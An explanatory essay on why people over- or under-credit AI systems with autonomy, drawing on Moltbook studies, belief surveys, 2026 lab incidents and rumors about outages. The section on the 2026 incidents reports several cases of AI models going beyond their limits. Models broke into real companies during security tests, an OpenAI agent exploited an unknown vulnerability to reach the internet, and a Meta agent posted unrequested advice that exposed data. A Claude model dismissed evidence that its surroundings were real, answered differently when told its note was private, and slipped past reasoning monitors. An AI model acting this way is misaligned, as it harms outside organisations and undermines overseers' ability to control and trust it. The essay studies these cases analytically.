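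Using the system also seems to have led people to rate its cognitive capacities lower. Among people who had seen the companion video, those who rated the models after working with Theta gave cognitive capacities 5.41, compared with 5.83 for those who rated them beforehand. Ratings were similarly lower after use among people who had seen the tool video. But participants had nothing at stake beyond their payment and could forget about Theta afterward. The experiments show that a description can make a system seem more likely to have a mind, but not what happens when people need to predict a system they work under.

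### What observers saw on Moltbook

In late January 2026, the website Moltbook gave the public thousands of such descriptions at once, apparently written by the machines themselves. It was a Reddit-style forum where only AI agents were supposed to post, while people watched. Many of the agents ran on OpenClaw, the open-source assistant whose "dreaming" job rewrites its memory. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) explains that an agent's owner first installed an instruction file from Moltbook. At regular intervals, called heartbeats, the agent then fetched a checklist from Moltbook's server and worked through it, looking at the feed and perhaps commenting or posting. So even when no person asked for a particular post, an owner had connected the agent and Moltbook had written its checklist.

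People who saw only the posts on Moltbook got a different impression. Agents posted about their own consciousness and founded a religion, Crustafarianism, based on lobsters and molting. According to Futurism, some agents posted about an "agent-only language" for talking without human oversight, and the investor Bryan Johnson found a manifesto for the "total purge" of humans "terrifying". The Associated Press (2026) reported that Elon Musk saw the "very early stages of the singularity", the point at which AI might surpass human intelligence. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called Moltbook the most incredible "sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently, though he later called it a "dumpster fire".

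None of these observers depended on Moltbook, so their reactions mostly show how strongly human-like cues can influence people. The posts were fluent, written in the first person and laid out like conversations on a human forum. Readers were also already familiar with stories about machines waking up and turning on their makers, which are older than computers.

Much of the evidence soon proved unreliable. Santiago Cortes reports in ArtReview that the screenshot behind Karpathy's remark was fabricated, and that other viral screenshots were traced to people with AI businesses to promote. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* adds that many of the most popular X posts about the site were fake, including one in which an agent seemed to publish its owner's credit card details. Researchers at the security company Wiz found that anyone could access Moltbook's database, which showed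 about 17,000 human accounts behind a claimed 1.5 million agents. The news site 404 Media found that the flaw also let people post as any agent.

The famous posts weren't typical either. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) searched 137,485 posts from the first nine days for keywords and counted 13,644 favorable to humans and 646 hostile to them. Keyword searches are crude, and some of the hostile posts were satire. Still, favorable posts outnumbered hostile ones 21 to 1, whereas the screenshots gave the impression that hostility was common.

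Some commentators then went to the other extreme. Schneier on Security's *On Moltbook* (2026) quotes an MIT Technology Review article that called even the posts written by bots "more puppetry than autonomy". In the same article, Cobus Greyling of Kore.ai, which develops agent-based systems, said that "nothing happens without explicit human direction". He is right if "direction" includes setting up an agent and describing its personality, but if he meant that a person asked for each post, that claim needed evidence just as the talk of robot uprisings did.

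### Estimating who was acting

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to use the timing of posts to tell whether AI agents were posting on their own or being prompted by people. He reasoned that an agent running on a timer should post at fairly even intervals, while one that a person prompts at will should post irregularly. He measured irregularity with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts divided by the average gap.

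Suppose an agent posts after gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours. The average gap is 4 hours, and the gaps differ from it by 0, 0, 1 and −1. The squares of these differences average 0.5, so the standard deviation is about 0.71 hours. Dividing that by the average gap gives a coefficient of variation of about 0.18. Another agent posts after gaps of 0.5, 12, 1 and 2.5 hours. Its average gap is also 4 hours, but the squared differences average about 21.9, so the standard deviation is about 4.68 hours and the coefficient is about 1.17.

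Li classified agents with a coefficient below 0.5 as autonomous, those above 1.0 as human-influenced and the rest as ambiguous. The data covered 226,938 posts over fourteen days. Of the agents with at least five posts, the minimum for classification, Li classified 15.3% as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and 29.9% as ambiguous. By this measure, the agent with a coefficient of 0.18 would be acting on its own schedule, and the one with 1.17 would have a person influencing it.

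He then looked for the origins of six viral themes. For each, he found the earliest post or comment containing certain keywords, checked the timing of the account that wrote it, and compared how common the theme was before and after Moltbook went offline because of the security breach.

| Theme | Timing of the first account | Decline after the shutdown | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.53-fold | Probably started by a human |
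| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.88-fold | Probably started by a human |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | 2.48-fold | Probably started by a human |
| Hostility to humans | Ambiguous (0.88) | 7.22-fold | Probably started by a human |
| Talk of "my human" | Not classified | 3.93-fold | Suggested by the platform |
| Secret languages | Not classified | 1.55-fold | Mixed |

Moltbook's own instruction file had suggested that agents share something they had "helped your human with today", but many readers took the phrase "my human" as a touching or sinister sign of how agents saw their owners.

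Li mainly checked the timing method against the shutdown, which he says lasted 44 hours, although the start and end times he gives are about 68 hours apart. When the site came back, owners had to reconnect all of their agents. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li concluded that agents under close human control had returned first, as one would expect if irregular timing was a sign of human involvement.

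### How far the timing method can be trusted

Of the 55,932 agents, 46,094 had fewer than five posts, which was too few for the method to classify them. It therefore classed only 2.7% of all agents as autonomous and 9.6% as human-influenced. These data don't support headlines claiming that most agents on Moltbook are autonomous, or that most are human-influenced.

The other signals Li examined didn't support the timing evidence either. If irregular posting means a person is involved, one might expect irregular accounts to contain more promotion or more signs of completing an assigned task. Li found no significant association between timing and such content, or between timing and the kind of Twitter account that owned the agent. Both associations had a strength of 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. He takes this to mean that the signals capture different aspects of human influence, which is possible,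 since an owner can schedule advertisements every four hours. It is equally possible that one or more of the signals don't measure human influence at all.

A more serious problem is that an agent can post irregularly without any person prompting it. Suppose an agent wakes every four hours and posts with probability *p* each time, whatever it did before. The coefficient of variation of the gaps between its posts is then √(1 − *p*). If it posts on half of its wake-ups, its expected score is 0.71, which Li would call ambiguous. To count as autonomous, it would have to post on more than three quarters of them. But the checklist left the decision whether to post to the model, so agents score as less autonomous when they use the discretion that makes them interesting.

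Events on the site could also push a score above 1.0. Twenty gaps of exactly four hours and one gap of 44 hours give a coefficient of 1.44, so the shutdown alone could make a perfectly regular agent look human-influenced. Li describes removing gaps of less than a second from the calculation but doesn't mention removing the shutdown. Then, on February 5, in the middle of his study period, Moltbook changed the recommended time between check-ins from a few hours to 30 minutes, as Zerhoudi and colleagues found from archived copies of the instructions. An agent that made ten posts at four-hour intervals and then forty at half-hour intervals would score 1.17, the same as the erratic agent in the example above, because it had followed instructions.

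Zerhoudi and colleagues used the same statistic and drew nearly the opposite conclusion. Of the 100 most active agents still posting near the end of their 40-day study, 99 had irregular timing. But these agents acted in rapid bursts, and the busiest of them had a median gap of 0.012 seconds. No person types that fast, so the researchers saw the irregularity as a sign of automation. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Zerhoudi and colleagues counted comments as well as posts and set their threshold at 0.7. Still, the results show that irregular timing alone can't identify a human.

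The shutdown is weaker confirmation than it first appears. Regular agents also needed their owners to reconnect them, so an early return shows that an owner was paying attention, but not that the owner was writing or requesting the posts. Any agent that posted both before and after the shutdown also had a very long gap in its record, and the gap itself may have made it look irregular. Li also gives conflicting accounts of the return, writing elsewhere in the paper that agents on timers resumed before their owners re-engaged. He collected the data, analyzed them and wrote the paper in less than three weeks, relying heavily on AI tools, and warns that errors may remain.

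Li stresses that none of the viral themes began with a clearly autonomous agent, but he could classify only four of the six accounts that first posted them. The chance that four randomly chosen classifiable agents would all be non-autonomous is 0.847⁴, or about 51%. The declines after the shutdown are also hard to interpret, because all six themes declined, including "my human", which Li himself attributes to the platform. He treats the polish of the first consciousness post and the absurd humor of the first Crustafarian post as signs of human writing, but language models can easily produce both.

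Activity on Moltbook peaked during business hours in North America and Europe. Because agents can run at any hour, Zhang and colleagues infer that people were running most of them interactively. They may be right, but OpenClaw runs on the owner's computer, so a laptop that someone closes at night would produce the same pattern even if nobody prompted the agent.

The best evidence against the viral story is the fabricated screenshots, the marketing accounts and the open database, rather than the timing analysis. They show directly that specific posts were fake or that people could have written them, but they don't show how many of the remaining posts a person asked for.

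### A few loud accounts

Forum readers can also easily mistake the output of a few accounts for the mood of a population. Li found that four accounts had written 32.4% of all comments up to February 5, nearly all of them on that day. When two of these accounts commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. He concludes that one person was running all four with a script, although their comments were more varied than he would have expected from a single operator. Three of the four names also appear in Zhang and colleagues' list of the highest-scoring posts on the site, with posts titled "Awakening to Autonomy" and "Breaking Free from Human Chains", among others, so the most prominent calls for AI independence probably came from scripted accounts.

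The pattern continued after the first excitement had passed. In *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community*, Cha and Kim (2026) searched posts from April and May for strong claims about AI agents as a group, such as what "we agents" are owed or threatened by. Only 26 of 227 authors made such claims, and two of them made 44% of the claims. The researchers used one language model to find the claims, and a second model confirmed only 19 of the 50 it checked, so the exact shares are uncertain. They also note that the prompts or training of a few busy accounts could explain the concentration.

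Moltbook's operator influenced the agents' activity more than most observers noticed. Around March 1, it instructed agents not to post just because some time had passed. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that average daily posts fell from about 33,900 to 17,600. They had only four days of data after the change, but if the effect is real, one sentence from the operator roughly halved posting among agents that had looked like a society.

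### What the owners say

In *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, published in September, Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 agent owners in July and August and surveyed 53. Fifty of the 53 survey respondents had changed their agent's setup at some point, and about two thirds did so at least weekly. Just over half had supplied material of their own, and 45% had given the agent a persona.

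The owners interviewed influenced their agents in ways that the labels "autonomous" and "human-influenced" don't capture well. One owner had told his agent to focus on the cost of food. When it kept "responding to the same stuff", he widened its subject to finance. An artist gave his agent a few ideas, including theology, an invented religion and the biology of slugs, and was surprised by themes he had "never explicitly told it" to pursue. A third owner, who used his agent for promotion, "didn't really care too much" what it posted as long as it earned points and nobody flagged it as spam.

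These owners chose the subject and the source material, and the model produced posts that they hadn't planned. An agent like this could post every four hours without a prompt and score as autonomous on Li's measure even if its owner adjusted its personality every week. Post times are evidence only of who started an action, not of where the ideas came from, let alone whether the agent had goals of its own.

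Owners who knew how their agents worked still took the intentional stance, explaining the agents' behavior in terms of beliefs and desires. One man had developed his agent through long conversations and given it books that had influenced him, so he knew better than anyone reading a screenshot how much he had shaped it. He still described his approach as "Let's see what it wants when I'm not involved", hoping for an original thought. The approach was sensible enough as an experiment.

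The 11 owners who agreed to talk were a narrow group. All were men, most worked in technology, and the researchers had chosen many of them because their agents' posts were unusually varied. They described agents that had lasted for weeks or months, not the ones behind the first viral posts. Moltbook doesn't record whether a person drafted or edited a post, so nobody can independently check what the owners said.

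## Why people overlook what AI systems do on their own

The first observers of Moltbook mostly credited its agents with more autonomy than the evidence supported. Under-attribution, the opposite error, is harder to study because people who don't notice that a system has acted can't report it. They explain the result another way, often by blaming themselves or one another.

### Automation that nobody notices

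An early paper from the project behind the ten News Feed theories documented this error. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, asked 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois, to imagine that a friend named Sarah had posted something for all her friends to see, and to say whether it would appear in their own feeds. Twenty-five (62.5%) thought it would. These 25 didn't know that an algorithm chose which posts to show them, although all but one of the 40 participants used Facebook every day.

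When these users missed a post, they thought they had scrolled too quickly or visited too rarely. Seven had also assumed that certain friends didn't post, until the researchers showed them everything those friends had posted. One thought a friend with family problems had closed her account. Another said of a friend whose posts never appeared, "I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to that person." These were sensible guesses, since friends do go quiet and drift apart. The clinic's office manager reasons in much the same way when she blames someone at the sister clinic for the moved appointments.

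The 15 participants who knew that an algorithm filtered their Facebook feed had not been on the site noticeably longer than the others, and did not have noticeably more friends there. But they used it more actively. They visited 27 times a day on average, compared with 7 for the rest (a few very heavy users probably raised the first average), and all of them had adjusted their feed settings. Eslami and colleagues conclude that people need this kind of active use to discover an algorithm without outside help. But knowing about the algorithm could also lead to more active use, because someone who knows that Facebook filters posts has more reason to change the settings. The seven participants who managed a Facebook page or group are better evidence. All seven knew about the algorithm, and Facebook showed them how many people each post had reached, which it didn't show other users.

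According to Social Science Space, the study ran from April to November 2013, so it can't show how many Facebook users are unaware of the algorithm today. But the reason they missed it still applies. In a paper that Eslami (2014) co-wrote, a prize-winning professor of medicine who heard that Facebook filtered his feed asked, "Why in the world would they do that?" Even some computer science graduate students hadn't known. According to the paper, some people would regard this lack of awareness as a success, since designers often want an interface to be invisible.

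The clinic's staff noticed what their assistant was doing because it moved eleven appointments in one night. If it had moved one a night, each change would have looked like a colleague's work, and the staff would have had no reason to look for another explanation.

### Expecting a chatbot to work like older software

People who know they are using AI may still picture it as an older kind of program. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, a US think tank, and Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 American adults and published the full data. In *How do people think AI works*, Mishra (2026) analyzed the answers to a question about what a chatbot does when asked something. Forty-five percent said it looks up the exact answer in a database, 21% said it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% thought a human in the background writes each answer. Only 28% chose the correct answer, that it guesses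 which words should come next from patterns it has learned.

The wrong answers describe things people have used for years, such as search engines, automated phone menus and live customer support. They also imply that the system decides almost nothing, since a database returns only what is stored in it and a script contains only what somebody wrote. A third of respondents similarly believed that programmers had written down rules for how a chatbot should write. If the clinic's billing clerk thinks of the assistant this way, she will look for a bad record or a bad rule to explain the moved appointments, and it won't occur to her that the model chose which ones to move.

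Using chatbots doesn't seem to correct this misunderstanding. Among regular users, 27% gave the right answer and 44% chose the database answer. Guessing among the four options would produce 25% correct answers, so some people may have been right by luck. The database answer also has some basis, because many chatbots can search the web or a company's files before replying. The survey didn't ask about autonomy, so its connection with under-attribution is an inference.

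Even an accurate understanding of chatbots can mislead people about agents. In the same survey, 86% correctly said that chatbots write and answer questions with text, while 4% wrongly said that they manage spreadsheets, which an agent with access to files can do. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked US adults in February what they first thought of in connection with AI, chatbots were also the most common technology named. A chatbot normally does nothing until someone types a message, so people who picture AI this way have little reason to wonder what an AI system did overnight.

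### "Only autocomplete"

The 28% who gave the right answer can make a different mistake and conclude that a system that predicts words can't do much else. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, argues that slogans such as "just autocomplete" turn a true statement about how developers train a model into a false one about what the finished product can do. Another slogan, "stochastic parrots", began as shorthand for a broad critique of large models, including the origins of their training data and the harms of human-like text. It became a folk theory when people, including researchers and policymakers, repeated it as a complete account of what the models are.

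The slogan that a model only predicts words leaves out what an agent does, which is to run the model in a loop and act on its output. At a clinic, for example, software gives the model the calendar and some instructions, and the model predicts a piece of text. The software treats part of that text as a command, such as moving a patient from Tuesday to Thursday, and carries it out. It then adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again. By morning the agent has rescheduled eleven patients, even though the model has only predicted words.

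Lin gives the example of GeneGPT, which connects a language model to online genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a test of genomics questions, while models without such tools scored between 0 and 0.44. He therefore recommends describing the whole system, including its tools and settings, before making claims about what it can do.

His six misconceptions include errors in both directions:

| Misconception | What is true in it | What it leaves out |
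|---|---|---|
| Language models are just autocomplete | Their basic training consists of predicting the next word | With tools and a loop, predictions become actions |
| They produce the average of the internet | They learn patterns from an enormous amount of text | Bland answers largely reflect prompts and settings |
| They just memorize their training data | They sometimes reproduce passages word for word | Most of their output recombines patterns from many sources |
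| They remember everything about a user, or nothing | The model itself doesn't change during use | The product may store notes and feed them back to the model |
| Safety training is a removable filter on a neutral core | Some filters do sit outside the model | Safety training alters the same weights that hold the model's skills |
| They think like humans, or understand nothing | They perform many tasks well | Skill at a task doesn't establish beliefs or desires, and their absence doesn't cancel the skill |

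Not knowing how an assistant's memory works can lead people to opposite errors about its autonomy. If the receptionist believes that the assistant remembers everything, she may suspect it of holding a grudge against a patient who often cancels. If she believes it starts fresh every night, she will miss a stored note from March that still affects whose appointments it moves.

Lin makes a conceptual argument and doesn't measure how many people hold each misconception or what they do as a result. He also states that language models have no unified beliefs or intentions, but his argument about autocomplete doesn't depend on this, because a system can move appointments without approval whether or not it believes anything.

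### The belief that danger reports are marketing

People may also discount evidence of autonomy because they distrust whoever reports it. When a developer announces that its model has done something dangerous, some observers see it as advertising, since they reason that a model that can break into a company must be powerful. Chirag Mehta, an analyst at Constellation Research, parodied Anthropic's message as "We are much better than OpenAI. We got 3." Constellation's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* asks in its headline whether the news was a "real worry or marketing".

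The suspicion has a reasonable basis. Developers sell the models they warn about, and outsiders often can't check the warnings. After Anthropic reported in November 2025 that Chinese attackers had used its coding agent, the security blog mbgsec (2025) complained that the company had shared no technical data that would let others investigate, and questioned why Chinese attackers would choose an American model when they had plenty of their own. Anthropic may also have a motive besides sales, because it supports a coordinated effort to pace the development of the most advanced AI and cites its own incidents as part of the case for this.

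These are good reasons to want evidence from someone other than the developer. They don't show that any particular report is false, because a company can also benefit from a true report.

### What the companies reported in 2026

In the summer of 2026, several companies had to describe similar events. Anthropic reported on July 30 that its Claude models had entered the real systems of three organizations during cybersecurity tests, and it later found a fourth incident. In each test, the model's task was to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve hidden information. The model was told in its prompt that there was no internet access, but a setup error had left the connection open. The models also ran without the safeguards in Anthropic's released products.

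Meta confirmed a case on August 5. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that an outside testing firm, Irregular, had set up the test incorrectly. On September 18, Google confirmed three cases from May. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the fictional target in Google's test had the same name as a real company, and that the model stopped once it detected that it had reached real companies. Irregular had worked on the tests at all three developers. Because one firm's mistake gave all the models the opportunity, the cases are not independent evidence of how often models do this.

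Anthropic first said that its models had attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation. In September, after a longer investigation, it revised this explanation, saying the models had discounted considerable evidence that their surroundings were real. In the most serious incident, the model repeatedly called the internet a simulation in its written reasoning. The investigators showed separate copies of that model the results it had received, one at a time and without the earlier context. The copies judged 79% of the results likely to come from real systems. The original model had clearly labeled incoming evidence as real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions.

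The other models behaved differently. One correctly identified its target as a real company but assumed, with little question, that the company was part of the exercise. Another spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, reached the wrong conclusion, and stopped when it discovered the mistake. Its stopping may have been luck, because it usually carried on when the investigators reran it from earlier points.

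A developer with complete transcripts can evidently fail to notice what its models have done if nobody has a reason to look. Anthropic overlooked these incidents at first, and reviewed 141,006 test runs only after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own (Fortune, 2026). The first three incidents involved six of those runs, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic did not find the fourth, which dated from January, in its first review because its search had missed a set of records.

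### How well the marketing theory fits

Google's behavior is difficult to explain as marketing, because a company seeking publicity would probably not have withheld the story for weeks. Google felt that the incidents did not require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), and it confirmed them only after The Wall Street Journal had reported them. Irregular says it notified the developers in late July, so Google probably kept quiet for about seven weeks after it learned of the incidents, rather than "for months", as TechSpot put it in the headline of *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026).

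Meta didn't say much about its case either. The Information reported it first, and in NPR's *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, Huo (2026) called the company's statement "very brief and vague". Publicity also brought Meta political trouble. In a letter to the company, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called such setup errors "unacceptable when the stakes are this high" and demanded federal testing standards and disclosure obligations.

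The marketing theory fits Anthropic better, since it volunteered its findings and described them at length. But its second account was less flattering than its first. Anthropic called the models' behavior misaligned, meaning not what their developer intended, and admitted that its checks before release had given no warning of a problem this severe. It also published the transcript of the most serious incident, which gives outsiders much more to examine than the 2025 report did, and agreed to an independent investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A company in this position might well want to publish its own account before somebody else does, which would also be a commercial motive but would give it no reason to exaggerate.

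Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that on August 4 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body with no model to sell, reported that a Claude model had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so an accidental connection can't explain this case.

Commercial interest can also lead companies to understate what their models do. The word "misconfiguration" suits a developer because it directs attention to the people who set up the test. Some coverage had the same emphasis. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) ran under the line "The details point to human error on this one." Human error explains why the connection was open, but not what the model did with it. It explains even less in OpenAI's case, where the agent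 reached the internet by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026).

### Which claims about autonomy the incidents support

The incidents support the four claims bundled into "it acts on its own" to very different degrees.

Anthropic's runs are the strongest evidence that models can work for long periods without approval. They lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, and no person intervened in the exchange between the model and its tools. One run contained 1,881 actions. The testers, not the models, decided that the runs would work this way. But people who think of AI as a chat window that waits for the next question badly underestimate what these systems can do.

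The evidence on whether AI systems take unrequested actions is mixed. Constellation Research points out that neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's incidents would have happened without prompting, and people did start every run and tell the model to break into something. But nobody asked for an attack on a real outside organization. In a more ordinary case at Meta, an engineer asked an AI agent to analyze a colleague's technical question on an internal forum, and the agent also posted a public reply on its own, according to Bonifield (2026). The reply's inaccurate advice led to employees having unauthorized access to company and user data for almost two hours.

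The incidents offer little evidence that the models had goals of their own, and Anthropic found none beyond the assigned task. It also reran the model involved in the most serious incident from points near its harmful actions, with and without a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Without the reminder, the model never stopped. It stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before the next action, but only 40% of the time when three of its own turns came in between. The 90% rate would be surprising if the model had been pursuing some private aim. A model can therefore go far beyond the limits of a task while still trying to complete it.

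Anthropic also found no attempt to conceal evidence or evade oversight in the four incidents. It is less certain whether the model in the most serious incident was sincere when it called its surroundings a simulation. When investigators interrupted reruns to ask whether its actions might cause real harm, it acknowledged the possibility 13% of the time, and 27% of the time when they described its answer as a private note that the operators wouldn't read. Anthropic considers this effect small, and found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

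People can overlook what AI systems do even when the systems don't hide it. Fortune reports that OpenAI's models had exchanged messages on an internal board without the company's knowledge. By itself, this shows only that nobody at OpenAI had been reading the board. Anthropic tested whether new automated monitors that read a model's reasoning would have caught the company's own incidents. The monitors would have missed the most serious one because, after reading the model's reasoning, they also concluded that the environment was simulated.

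## How uncertainty turns suspicion into rumor

A person who suspects that an AI system acted on its own usually can't confirm it, so they mention it to someone else. The suspicion becomes a rumor when others repeat it without checking it. A rumor is an unverified claim that people pass on to make sense of an uncertain or threatening situation, and it may be true. One of the five explanations for the clinic's moved appointments was right, but all five were rumors by lunchtime.

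In November 2026, much of the United States was in the clinic's position, depending on systems it could not look inside. Flights stopped nationwide, email and bank services failed, and many people blamed AI. Psychologists and sociologists have studied rumors since the Second World War, and their theories explain much of what followed.

### A week of failures

The failures came close together. The table lists the main ones and the causes the operators gave, based on *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) and *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026).

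| Date | What failed | Cause the operator gave |
|---|---|---|
| November 11 | Microsoft 365, including Outlook and Teams | A "latent defect" in a network fix that the company had begun deploying in the summer, plus high traffic and reduced capacity |
| November 13 | Flight departures nationwide, for over four hours | A flood of network traffic that destabilized old equipment |
| November 16 | Some JPMorgan Chase transactions | An internal software bug |
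| November 16 | United Airlines departures | A technology problem |
| November 17 | Apple's App Store and other services | An internal update |
| November 17 | Sign-ins on Marriott's website and app | A technical issue |
| November 17 | A classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA) | Went down during "scheduled routine maintenance" |

*Bots amplified conspiracy theories and panic about recent tech outages* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Workday, whose software many employers use for payroll and staff records, also had an outage on November 13. The government and most of the companies said there was no evidence that the failures were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft added that "AI / agents" did not cause its outage.

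People who suspected an attack had some reason to. Someone had breached an unclassified CIA system, as the press reported on November 24, and AI developers had admitted over the summer that their models had broken into real companies during tests.

### The suspicion about an air traffic tool

The grounded flights gave people their most specific reason to blame AI. On November 10 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had expanded SMART, an $875 million AI-powered system, to the whole country, and three days later the agency stopped departures nationwide.

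SMART has little autonomy, because people decide whether to act on anything it produces. According to *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system* (Ortutay and Funk, 2026), it combines 200 streams of data, such as weather, flight paths and staffing. A team near Washington uses it to send recommendations to the FAA's command center, which relays them to air traffic controllers to consider. But the suspicion dated back to at least October, when House Democrats asked for an audit of the software, partly because they feared that it might "hallucinate safety-critical information".

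Officials and the developer responded quickly on November 13, but the details took longer:

- *About 3:30 p.m. Eastern time.* The FAA halted departures, according to the FAA's *Nationwide Ground Stop*. The FAA's first statement blamed "communication issues" and promised updates.
- *By 4:53 p.m.* Two law enforcement officials had told CNN that early reports did not point to a cyberattack, as noted by Altman and Rogoway (2026), in *FAA Orders Ground Stop For All Flights Across The U.S*.
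- *While flights were still on the ground.* A reporter raised the timing of SMART's expansion with Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin on live television. "We're looking at that," he replied, according to Tangermann (2026), in *Entire US Airspace Shut Down*. Air Space Intelligence, the startup that designed SMART, denied any connection.
- *That evening.* Flights resumed at 8:15. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy told reporters that there was "no possible way" SMART could have affected what happened. Mullin said investigators had found no evidence of AI-related interference, although they were still looking. Both statements appear in Ryan (2026), in *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*.
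- *Saturday.* Transportation Department and FAA leaders repeated the denial.
- *By Monday.* The FAA had published a technical account, which appears in Halldale's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop*.

Duffy argued that SMART isn't connected to the computer systems controllers use to follow aircraft. This rules out a bad instruction from SMART to those systems, but not every other way SMART could have affected them, since a program that only reads data can still overload the network it reads from.

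The FAA's technical account is better evidence. About 1,000 connection attempts were hitting the network every four to five seconds, and they disrupted radar and radio at 17 of the 22 centers that control high-altitude traffic. Investigators found the excess traffic at a radar station in Amarillo, Texas, and a radio station in El Dorado, Arkansas. The network stabilized when L3Harris, the network contractor, blocked both sites. The FAA and L3Harris were still looking for the root cause, but nothing in this account requires SMART to have been involved.

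Mullin made the official position harder to follow. On Friday he had said there was no sign of AI interference, but on Monday, Walker reports, he suggested that AI systems able to write and change code could be contributing to the outages. The statements don't strictly contradict each other, because AI-written code is a different matter from SMART, but anyone who had heard the first could reasonably conclude that the government had changed its position.

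### Importance times ambiguity

The best-known theory of when rumors arise comes from the psychologists Gordon Allport and Leo Postman. In *The Psychology of Rumor* (1947), written after years of wartime rumors, they proposed that the amount of rumor in circulation varies with the importance of the subject to the people concerned, multiplied by the ambiguity of the evidence:

*R* ~ *i* × *a*

Because importance and uncertainty are multiplied, not added, a rumor needs both. If the clinic's staff can look up who moved each appointment, they have nothing to guess about, however much the appointments matter. If a glitch changes the color of the calendar, nobody will care enough to spread theories about it.

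The November outages seem to fit this pattern because they affected people's money, travel and work, and the first explanations were thin. Sabin reports that, according to the social media monitoring company PeakMetrics, speculative posts about the Microsoft outage nearly tripled on its second day, after the disruption had lasted more than 12 hours. By then nearly one post in five offered an alternative explanation.

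These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because a longer outage not only leaves people without an explanation for longer but also disrupts more of their work, so importance and ambiguity probably rose together. Posts of every kind may also have increased, and Sabin gives no first-day share to compare with the later one in five.

The rule also has weak support in controlled research. In Allport and Postman's own experiments, people passed a description of a picture along a chain, dropping some details and exaggerating others. The experiments didn't test how many rumors circulate. In 1955 Stanley Schachter and Harvey Burdick had a school principal take pupils out of their classes without explanation, and found more rumor among classmates who had seen this happen, which supports the rule's claim about ambiguity. The evidence on importance is less consistent, partly because researchers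 have had trouble measuring importance.

Multiplying importance by ambiguity also gives results that depend on the scale used. Suppose people rate two topics from 0 to 10. The first scores 8 for importance and 1 for ambiguity, and the second scores 3 for each. The products are 8 and 9, so the second topic should produce more rumor. If the same people use a scale from 1 to 11, every score goes up by one and the products become 18 and 16, so the first topic should produce more, even though neither topic has changed. Multiplication makes sense only if zero on each scale means "none", and there is no agreed zero for importance or ambiguity. The rule is best read as a reminder that rumors need both, not as a law that could predict how many posts an outage will produce.

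### Rumor as improvised news

In *Improvised News* (1966), the sociologist Tamotsu Shibutani described rumor as a way for people in an unclear situation to work out together what is going on. It develops when they want more news than official channels supply. He had seen rumors flourish in the camps where the US government held Japanese Americans during World War II, among people with urgent questions and little reliable information. Allport and Postman had mostly treated rumor as a distortion of the truth, which Shibutani thought overlooked why people spread rumors.

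On this view, people discussing a rumor play different roles. One brings a report, another suggests what it means and another asks for proof. They compare explanations fairly carefully when the pressure is moderate, but their standards drop when they are very excited, and they may then accept whatever fits the mood.

The suspicion about SMART was the careful kind. People looking at the grounded flights asked what had changed recently, as an engineer with a broken system often would, and found a new AI tool. The method was sound, but it failed because the public didn't know about another recent change. L3Harris had been deploying a new router at the El Dorado site. The FAA had not established that the router was the root cause, but it was a much better lead than SMART because the excess traffic came from that site.

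Shibutani's theory also explains why a quick denial may not be enough. Within hours people had heard that SMART wasn't responsible, but not what was. They still needed an explanation, and "communication issues" described the symptom. (Experiments on denials test separately whether such statements work.)

Shibutani's theory fits less well when some participants aren't trying to solve anything. A fabricated statement attributed to JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, fed speculation that North Korean and Russian hackers were behind the banking outages. Whoever invented it wasn't looking for the truth, though people who repeated it may have been. The theory is also hard to disprove, because almost any speculation can look like an attempt at an explanation in hindsight.

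### Anxiety, belief and a personal stake

By the late twentieth century, psychologists had enough studies to revise the original rule. Ralph Rosnow, who reviewed them in *Inside Rumor* (1991), replaced importance and ambiguity with four conditions:

- *General uncertainty*: many people don't know what is happening or what will happen next.
- *Personal anxiety*: an individual fears a bad outcome.
- *Credulity*: the person finds the rumor believable.
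- *Outcome-relevant involvement*: the person has a stake in how things turn out.

Rosnow distinguishes general uncertainty from personal anxiety. A traveler stuck in an airport on November 13 and someone reading about it at home faced much the same uncertainty, but the traveler had more at stake and was probably more anxious. On Rosnow's account, the traveler would therefore have been more likely to pass on a rumor. In the studies he reviewed, spreading rumors was more closely related to anxiety than to uncertainty.

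People may believe a rumor because it fits what they already have good reason to think. In *AI Probably Didn't Cause the National Ground Stop*, Greenwood (2026) argues that technology companies and the Trump administration had spent years telling the public how powerful and dangerous AI is, so they shouldn't be surprised when people blame AI for a failure. Greenwood also predicts that people will keep blaming AI whatever new evidence appears. The first argument is plausible, but Greenwood doesn't measure how many people held the belief or whether any of them later dropped it.

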